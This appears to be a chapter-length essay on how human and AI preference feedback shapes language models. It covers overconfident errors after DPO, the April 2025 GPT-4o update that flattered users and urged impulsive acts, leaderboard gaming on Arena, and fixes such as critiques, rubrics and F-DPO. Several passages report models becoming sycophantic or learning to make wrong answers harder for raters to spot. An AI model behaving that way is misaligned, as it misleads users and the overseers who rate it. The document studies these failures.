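In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for this kind of overconfidence. They asked the pretrained and finished chat versions of each model 22,267 factual questions, and counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The pretrained versions each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers, while the chat versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many.

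Those multiples exaggerate the change, because the chat versions were also confidently right much more often. Of the confident answers, 3–4% were wrong for the pretrained versions and 11–26% for the chat versions. This is still a serious loss of calibration, since a calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it is at least 95% sure of.

The chat format accounts for a good part of the increase in confident errors. Huang and colleagues also tested the chat versions of three models without their usual formatting. In their counts, this removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B, but they still conclude that changes inside the models cause most of it. The format's share is uncertain, because removing the formatting may have lowered the models' confidence simply by making the input unfamiliar. Even without the formatting,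 the chat versions made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained versions.

The paper's figures also conflict on whether the chat versions are less accurate overall. In the main results, accuracy falls in every model, with Mistral-7B dropping from 52.3% to 41.6%. In an appendix breakdown, Mistral-7B's accuracy rises on both sets of questions, from 28.5% to 38.2% and from 45.1% to 59.6%. Both sets of figures show a large increase in confident errors, but their accuracy results can't both be correct if the conditions were the same.

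These figures concern probabilities inside the model, which users normally don't see. An assistant can write "I think" when these probabilities are overconfident, or sound certain when they are low. Raters' preference for answers without hedges affects the wording more directly. The probabilities matter most to developers who want software to flag doubtful answers. One common check is to ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models but only 0.51 on chat models, which is little better than guessing.

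### Which stage of training adds the confident errors

Finished chat models have been through several kinds of training, so comparing them with pretrained models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Huang and colleagues therefore tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after every stage of training. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Version of Tülu 3 | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Confident answers that were wrong |
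|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After checkable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

DPO, the only stage that trained on preferences, added 363 confident errors, more than either of the other two stages. SFT and training on checkable rewards added 426 between them, so preference training accounts for a little under half of the increase in this model. The order of the stages may also matter, since DPO started from a model that SFT had already made more confident.

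This effect can occur without human raters. Huang and colleagues also tracked Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B and trained on AI-generated preference labels from the UltraFeedback dataset. Its confident errors rose from 13 to 655 at the DPO stage. The comparison is rough because its answers also became about three times as long. However, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which does not depend on length, also fell sharply.

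In a more controlled experiment, they trained the chat version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. One pass through the data raised the number of confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes, the number had reached 2,409 and accuracy had dropped by almost four percentage points. The labels were the same throughout, so repetition must have caused the additional errors.

The DPO loss encourages confident errors because, with a single label per pair, it keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows. When Huang and colleagues capped the gap and trained on the same labels, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes instead of 2,409, and its accuracy improved. Collecting several labels per pair might have a similar effect, since a split vote also limits the gap, but they did not test this.

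### False answers without any raters

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models would make things up even without training on human preferences. Their main example is birthdays. A little-known person's birthday can't be predicted from other facts about them, so a model can only learn it from training data that includes it. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text in which people state dates, so when it hasn't learned a date, it tends to produce a plausible one.

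To estimate how often this happens, they borrow an idea from Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed altogether. In a simplified model of such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and calibration is perfect, the model gets at least 18% of such questions wrong. If N is 1 million instead, this minimum falls to about 8%.

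The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't involve raters. It also implies that a well-calibrated model can still be untruthful. For example, the model can repeatedly give false birthdays, as long as it assigns each date a suitably low probability. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but a model that always did this would be bad at predicting text.

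Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think this mostly fails because developers judge models by tests that mark answers right or wrong. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it was more than 90% sure.

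Kalai and colleagues support this argument about incentives with a proof and a survey of tests, not a training experiment. The incentive is indirect when a test only influences which model a developer releases, and direct when the developer trains on checkable rewards, which usually score answers the same way.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their ability from training with checkable rewards, but they still make up facts. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked several systems for the title of Kalai's dissertation. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 gave a false title and the wrong year. R1 could reliably count the letters in a word, a task that DeepSeek's V3 model got wrong ten times out of ten. Working step by step helps a model count, but it can't supply a title or date the model never learned.

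One invented dissertation is little evidence of how often reasoning models do this, and R1's training also included some preference data. The last stage of Tülu 3's training is cleaner evidence, because it used only checkable rewards and still raised confident errors from 621 to 852.

### Errors that are hard to spot

Right-or-wrong grading and human comparisons can both encourage guessing, but only fallible raters reward an error for being hard to notice. Suppose a model's guess has a 20% chance of being right, and raters catch 30% of wrong guesses. They accept the guess 76% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7). If the model learns to make its errors less obvious, so that raters catch only 10%, acceptance rises to 92%. An accurate grader would give the guess an average score of 0.2 in both cases, so training with it would not reward the model for making its errors less obvious.

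Wen and colleagues ran a control that tests this difference. They trained new models for both tasks, rewarding only outputs that were actually correct, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the programming task, raters' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. On the reading task, raters often chose "unsure", because training had not rewarded the model for writing convincing arguments.

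If these runs used the same shortened prompts as the main experiment, which seems likely, then missing text can't be the only reason wrong answers became more convincing, and the choice of reward must also have mattered. The control shows less about preference labels, because the flawed programming reward was a pair of tests and one of the flawed reading rewards came from judgements of single answers. Neither team has run it with the full story in the prompt, ordinary human comparisons as the reward, and new raters to judge the results.

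## What user votes and ratings did to deployed assistants

Besides hiring raters, companies collect judgements from the people who use their assistants. They provide thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better.

Users know what they wanted from a prompt, whereas InstructGPT's hired contractors had to infer it. Users can also test some answers, such as a spreadsheet formula, by trying them. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts on answers to their own prompts. That is truer of what the user wanted than of the facts, since people often ask questions because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks why it is colder in winter, for example, is badly placed to notice if a friendly explanation is wrong.

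Users also rate answers addressed to them, so any flattery in an answer is aimed at the person rating it. They have no rating instructions to follow, so one thumbs-down may mean that a claim was false, another that the assistant refused, and a third that the answer was right but unwelcome. Hardly anyone checks their ratings. A company can give hired raters test questions with known answers or show them the same item twice, but Cai and Li point out that it can't do this inside a user's own conversation.

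### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied more on ratings of this kind when it trained an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

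OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also altered how ChatGPT uses memory (what it retains about a user) and added fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

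Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still have favoured flattery when combined. Suppose an honest reply scores 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 2 points in favour of flattery. The honest reply would still score 1 point higher after either change alone, but 1 point lower after both.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released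 the model.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test relied partly on the same kind of judgement that the update had added to training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training will produce more of it, and the more flattering model will also score well in the test.

By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

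OpenAI says that each change in the update, including the use of thumbs data, "may have played a part" in making ChatGPT sycophantic, and it calls this an early assessment, though people often cite the episode as proof that thumbs data was the cause. OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs signal, or say how much weight the signal had. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the sycophancy. It's also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was, because OpenAI's first account describes it as a normal part of training and the second as an addition in this update. The experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers more highly make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they don't show how much of the change the thumbs data caused.

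### How public votes become a ranking

Public votes at Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, are much easier for outsiders to study. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how these votes become a ranking. The method uses the Bradley-Terry model, but gives a score to each AI model instead of each answer. Arena reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The calculation gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that meet more often. One model ranks clearly above another only if the uncertainty range around its score lies entirely above the other's.

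To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley relabel a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students, who did not know which model had written which answer, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Chiang and colleagues call them experts, although they were careful fact-checkers rather than specialists in the subject of each prompt.

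The "chance" columns below follow from how often each judge chose GPT-4-Turbo overall, assuming that nobody marked a tie.

| Who agreed | Against Llama-2-13B | Chance | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voter and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. The agreement rates are less impressive when compared with chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won so often that almost any two judges would agree most of the time. If the study counted ties as a separate label, chance agreement would be lower and the votes would exceed it by more. Agreement was above chance in five of the six comparisons, but these lopsided contests are a poor test of whether voters can judge two answers of similar quality.

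The paper attributes most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This fits the earlier rating experiments, in which crowdworkers missed most of the errors that careful checkers found. Some of the gap could also exist because voters knew what they had wanted, while the students had to guess.

### Length, formatting and tone

Since August 2024 the site has also offered a ranking that adjusts for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

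P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ · style difference)

They estimated γ from the votes along with the models' strengths. For length, the style difference is the gap between the two answers' token counts divided by their combined token count. A 20-token gap is therefore 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. Three other terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

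Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues also examined the effects of emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Emojis made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the votes for very negative answers came from people who had asked the assistant to insult them, in which case the user is the best judge of the answer.

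Both analyses are observational, and adjusting for length can penalise answers that are long because they work through a problem step by step. The adjusted score still reflects everything else that wins votes, including confident false claims in answers of ordinary length, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of letting a few large companies game its ranking. They found that companies could test several versions of a model anonymously, then publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the site, and they disclose this.

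Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting the same small model twice. It scored 1069 under one name and 1052 under the other, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

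A summary in the paper puts the advantage at about 100 points for testing 10 versions, but the main text puts it at about 50 points for testing 20. Arena replied that these figures come from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new users vote. It also said that the two scores for the identical model were within the normal margin of error.

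Pointing to the margin of error does not really answer the objection, since a company that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from that error. But luck alone can't produce 100 points. The identical models' scores had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. The best of 27 identical versions would then score a little over 20 points too high on average, and new votes after release would gradually remove the excess.

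A larger and more lasting gain requires versions that actually differ in how much voters like them. The two sides disagree about whether this is a problem. Arena says that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. In a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable as long as voters prefer better answers. If they also reward length and cheerfulness and overlook errors, a company that picks their favourite of 27 versions is optimising for those things too, even without a reward model.

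Meta, for example, submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the site that was not the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the customised version's battles and added the public version to the site. The customised version was among the models that dropped once the ranking adjusted for style and tone. This suggests style won it some votes, but nobody in these exchanges reports whether its answers were less accurate than the public version's.

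Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena-style prompts. They kept the amount of training fixed and raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the model would have gained on the real site, but it suggests that Arena data can teach a model to please a particular audience. Chiang and colleagues expected that audience to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

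Arena's current rules address lucky scores but not optimisation for the site's votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several unreleased versions of a model and may withdraw one before its test is finished. If they release a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new people have voted. Arena also gives companies conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models, so the site's users influence how assistants are developed as well as how they rank.

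### Voters who become harder to please

Users' standards can change even when the model does not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only pairs in which both models were fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

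Voters did not change their minds much about which model was better. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. (It had fallen during the first months, when there were few votes.)

Harsher newcomers explain only part of the change. The share also rose by 1.9 points a month among voters who stayed for at least a month, and later newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier ones. But the data identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. The data also omit the text of the prompts. The trend barely changed when Chen and colleagues used labels for language, topic and difficulty to account for harder questions, but such labels could miss a gradual change in what people ask.

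This matters for thumbs ratings because, like votes of "both are bad", they measure an answer against what the user has come to expect. If ChatGPT's users became pickier in the same way, an unchanged model would get more thumbs-down ratings each month, and old and new ratings in the same training set would mean different things. Comparisons between two answers seem to stay more consistent over time.

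### Estimating how attentive a user is

Cai and Li propose a way to screen users without test questions. A company shows each user answers from two different models, one of them known to be better on average, and records how often the user picks the better model. They assume that a user chooses model A's answer with probability

1/2 + η · (p − 1/2)

where p is the share of all people who would prefer A's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness. A user with η = 1 chooses like the population as a whole, and one with η = 0 tosses a coin.

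If p averages 0.74, a user with attentiveness η = 0.98 would pick model A about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and one with η = 0.2 about 27 times. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, until both estimates settle. The company then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

The company also has to know how much better model A is. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference (p = 0.6, η = 1) or barely attentive to a large one (p = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to find out.

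The test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. On prompts from UltraFeedback, the model trained by DPO on all the labels beat the original model 58% or 63% of the time, depending on how attentive the users were. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised these win rates to 64% and 67%. On prompts from HelpSteer3, filtering raised the win rate from 67% to 73% with one mix of users but only from 67% to 68% with the other. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users were equally likely to pick either answer.

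These results show that the method can find random clicking, the only fault the simulated users had. A reward model made the "attentive" choices, and the experiment treated those choices as correct. Real users can pay close attention and still prefer flattery or miss a mistake. If model A is popular because it is more agreeable, the method will score people who enjoy agreement as attentive and may discard those who don't. Someone with unusual needs could look careless for the same reason.

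Arena has a similar problem with people who click at random or type nonsense. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect them with a statistical test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same models. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of 25 users they had identified by hand as abnormal, and one of 25 normal users.

### Finding the change responsible

Deployment reveals problems that laboratory studies can only suggest. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from April 2025 was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Bad advice in a flattering answer can harm a user who acts on it, but not a crowdworker who is rating the answer to an invented question.

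A company that releases several changes together can't tell from users' reactions which one caused a problem. Even a randomised A/B test only compares the whole new version with the whole old one. To separate the effects of the thumbs signal, memory and fresher data completely, OpenAI would need to train eight versions, one for each combination. A simpler experiment would remove only the thumbs signal from the update. If sycophancy fell sharply, that signal was necessary for much of the problem, although it might still have been harmless without the other changes. OpenAI would also have to measure sycophancy and accuracy directly, because the April update had already done well on users' approval.

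## How other ways of collecting feedback perform

Most alternatives to the plain comparison are based on an explanation of why comparisons go wrong. For example, giving raters sources should help if they choose false answers because they can't check them, and more detailed labels should help if a single vote records too little. Testing one of these methods therefore also tests the explanation behind it. Some methods are meant to address raters' mistakes and others their honest differences of taste, and a method that helps with one problem can make the other worse.

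### Sources and search

Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), quoted web pages to support their answers, so raters could compare a claim with its source instead of relying on memory. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether help improves preference labels. They had the same raters label three similar sets of answer pairs, with more help each time, and trained a reward model on each set.

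| What the raters had | Average score of the reward model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The first gain is too small to mean much, because the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. With the full set of tools and rules, including a required search for factual questions, the same people produced much more useful labels. This supports the view that raters often choose badly because they can't check answers or don't bother to. But the raters could also consult AI assistants, so some of the gain may come from the assistants' assessments.

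*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested the effect of showing raters an AI fact-checker's evidence without its opinion. Raters judged whether claims were true, and these results cover only claims on which the AI was fairly unsure. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% in the baseline condition. When its verdict was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% against 61.5%). Other kinds of help raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it more when the AI was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

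An AI's explanation may be safe to show people if it sticks to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), crowdworkers followed wrong AI advice no more often when it came with an explanation built from relevant passages than when it came without one. The paper warns that an AI could still mislead people by quoting selectively.

An assistant can quote a source accurately in support of a false claim. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of an assistant that says George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, citing a document that says the novel came out that year. The document is right, but Orwell wrote the book in 1948. They therefore had one rater judge whether each sentence of an answer matched the documents, and another judge whether the sentence was true, with the help of web searches and reference works.

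A reward model trained on both labels was still poor at finding false sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34. F1 combines the share of false sentences a model finds with the share of sentences it flags that are false, so a model with a third on both would score about the same. A model trained only on whether each sentence was true scored 0.32. A model trained on one score per answer reached 0.26, but that comparison is less fair because it had to give every sentence in an answer the same score, which made the task nearly impossible.

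### Critiques that point out errors

Sources help only if the rater knows which claim to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique code so that raters did not have to find every problem themselves. On code with errors that language models had made naturally, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

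They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. Checking how often raters agreed would probably not have revealed these errors.

The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to mark down a correct answer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was rejecting false alarms.

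That contribution matters more as assistants improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of the answers that contain an error and 20% of those that don't. If 20 answers in 100 contain an error, the critic flags 16 bad answers and 16 good ones. If only 5 in 100 do, it flags 4 bad answers and 19 good ones, so a rater who trusts every critique will be wrong about most of the flagged answers.

These critics were themselves trained with RLHF. If the people who rate critiques can't check them, training could reward a critique for sounding right, which is the problem critiques are supposed to solve.

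### Separate scores and strength of preference

A developer can ask for a separate score on each quality instead of one overall choice, but then has to decide how much each score counts. To build their Chinese dataset, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and gave the four scores equal weight. Under this scheme, the friendly explanation of winter could score 2 for correctness and 5 for everything else, a total of 17. It would beat a dry, correct answer that scored 5 for relevance and correctness, 4 for clarity and 2 for completeness, a total of 16.

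Experiments by Hosking and colleagues suggest that a rater's overall impression can also influence the accuracy score. Ma and colleagues gave the accuracy question to a different person, which should reduce this problem, although the second rater could see the first one's label.

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, is designed to capture how much better the chosen answer is. It ranks comparisons by strength of preference and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger ones. The researchers tried three measures of strength on MultiPref. Using agreement among the four raters raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the score from ordinary training. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using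 the time raters took to answer did not help, perhaps because they also had to fill in other parts of the form.

Agreement works best of the three but is expensive because every pair needs several labels. It is also a doubtful measure of preference strength. If all four raters overlook the error in the friendly explanation of winter, ResponseRank treats their choice as one of the strongest preferences in the data. A two-to-two split between people with firm, opposite tastes has no majority to rank, and a three-to-one split looks like a weak preference even if everyone feels strongly. ResponseRank can reduce the influence of careless labels, but it doesn't reveal how much an answer matters to each person.

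### Rubrics

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer should contain, so a grader can check each item instead of forming a general impression. For the question about winter, it might require the answer to mention the tilt of the Earth's axis and deduct points for saying that the Earth is farther from the sun. A grader who knows little astronomy could apply it correctly.

The rubric's author therefore needs the knowledge that the grader lacks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, because few human-written rubrics were available. The models worked from reference answers and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. This gives the grader the knowledge in the reference answer, but it requires a good reference answer for every question. A rubric can also catch only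 the errors its author thought of, so an answer that explains the tilt correctly and then invents a statistic about winter deaths could get full marks.

*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run that used expert-curated rubrics, with an average of 7.4 criteria for each of 402 prompts. An AI judge scored a four-billion-parameter model's answers against these criteria. On 81 held-out test prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, or about 0.3 more criteria met per answer. The researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates the result, and the score on the training prompts began to fall after the third of five passes. They did not train the same model on ordinary comparisons, so the run doesn't show whether rubrics work better.

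Some newer methods derive the rubrics from preference data, which reintroduces the raters' mistakes. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric and another uses it to compare two answers, and both earn a reward when the verdict matches the existing human or AI label. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with multimodal generation, similarly revises or discards a new rubric if it doesn't lead to the labelled choice.

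Suppose most raters preferred the friendly explanation of winter. This check would reject a rubric that requires the tilt of the axis, because it would favour the other answer, but would accept one that requires a warm tone and a clear structure. The resulting criteria would look reasonable but leave out the one thing the raters missed. For questions of taste, the check is much less of a problem, because the aim is to find out what people like.

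### Checking labels at scale

Careful checking is too slow for millions of pairs, so Liu and colleagues used a small number of checked labels to guide AI raters. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled some pairs using search and other tools. The researchers then used a reward model trained on AI labels to predict the human labels. Where its predictions were wrong or uncertain, they looked for similar unchecked pairs, taking up to eight for each wrong prediction. Several AI models labelled these new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated the process eight times.

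The second stage was automated. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, even with only 51% confidence, the researchers skipped the AI check, and AI raters examined the rest. The researchers also used a second reward model, trained only on checked human labels, as another filter.

The resulting reward model did far better than its predecessor, which started from the same eight-billion-parameter language model.

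| Test | Predecessor | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy in RewardBench 2 | 69.9% | 84.6% |
| Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 49.3% | 86.5% |
| JudgeBench | 62.9% | 80.0% |

The RM-Bench result shows that a model trained on comparisons need not rate style above substance. The new model also had much more training data, but quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on the starting model. AI raters working without human examples raised the average score by only 0.1 points. Showing them similar pairs with human labels added another 0.9.

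In the second stage, an error that the reward model shares with the original label gets no AI check. Liu and colleagues found that adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed improved the reward model further, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong by the tests' standards. But if a rater preferred the shorter answer as a matter of taste, reversing the label records the opposite of what that person chose. The raters' instructions distinguished objective tasks from subjective and controversial ones, so a developer could limit the reversals to questions of fact.

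### More varied answers

Filtering can't recover a preference that raters never had a chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, the votes can't show that anyone wanted one that draws on faith.

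The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among Llama's default answer and three answers the researchers had prepared to express different values. The researchers also used the same prompts to test 21 language models on two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

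People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all of the models' English answers were secular and favoured self-expression. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis excludes every case where a participant chose Llama's default answer.

They propose having one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security from 30% to 53%. They then trained models to favour each of the four kinds of value. The trained models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time when trained on the varied sets, but only about half the time when trained on ordinary sets, even when those answers came from 21 different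 models.

GPT-4o supplied the labels in these training tests and also judged the results. Since it did both in every condition, the comparison still shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn. But the tests don't measure how well the models would learn the preferences of real people, who are less consistent than an AI applying a single value.

The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,582 of the prompts have at least ten raters each. The earlier datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 also had several raters per pair, although the researchers call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompt. Community Alignment's raters explained 44% of their choices,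 which could help researchers tell differences in values from mistakes.

Variety matters for factual errors too. If all four explanations of winter are based on the Earth's distance from the sun, raters cannot vote for a correct one. But an instruction to represent diverse values is the wrong fix, since it might add another appealing falsehood. For a question of fact, a developer needs at least one correct answer in the set and a rater who can recognise it.

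### Rewarding factual accuracy directly

A developer can also overrule raters when they prefer a false answer to a true one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* with F-DPO, a modified version of DPO.

First, GPT-4o-mini marks each answer in a preference dataset as factual or not. The researchers add more false answers by having a model insert believable errors into true ones. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, they swap the preference labels. If both are true or both are false, they keep the original preference.

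The model then trains on this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β · (m − λ·d))

m = ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

As in ordinary DPO, m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The new part is λ·d. After the swaps, d is 1 if the chosen answer is true and the rejected one is false. Otherwise, d is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The researchers set λ at 100.

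F-DPO therefore keeps updating the model on true–false pairs for much longer than ordinary DPO does. The strength of the update is proportional to σ(−β(m − λ·d)). With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO's updates have nearly stopped by the time m reaches 50, because σ(−5) is 0.007. At the same m, F-DPO's updates on a true–false pair are still almost at full strength, because λ·d is 100 and σ(5) is 0.993.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models' answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of answers that scored below 5, which the researchers call the hallucination rate.

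| Model | Before training | After DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

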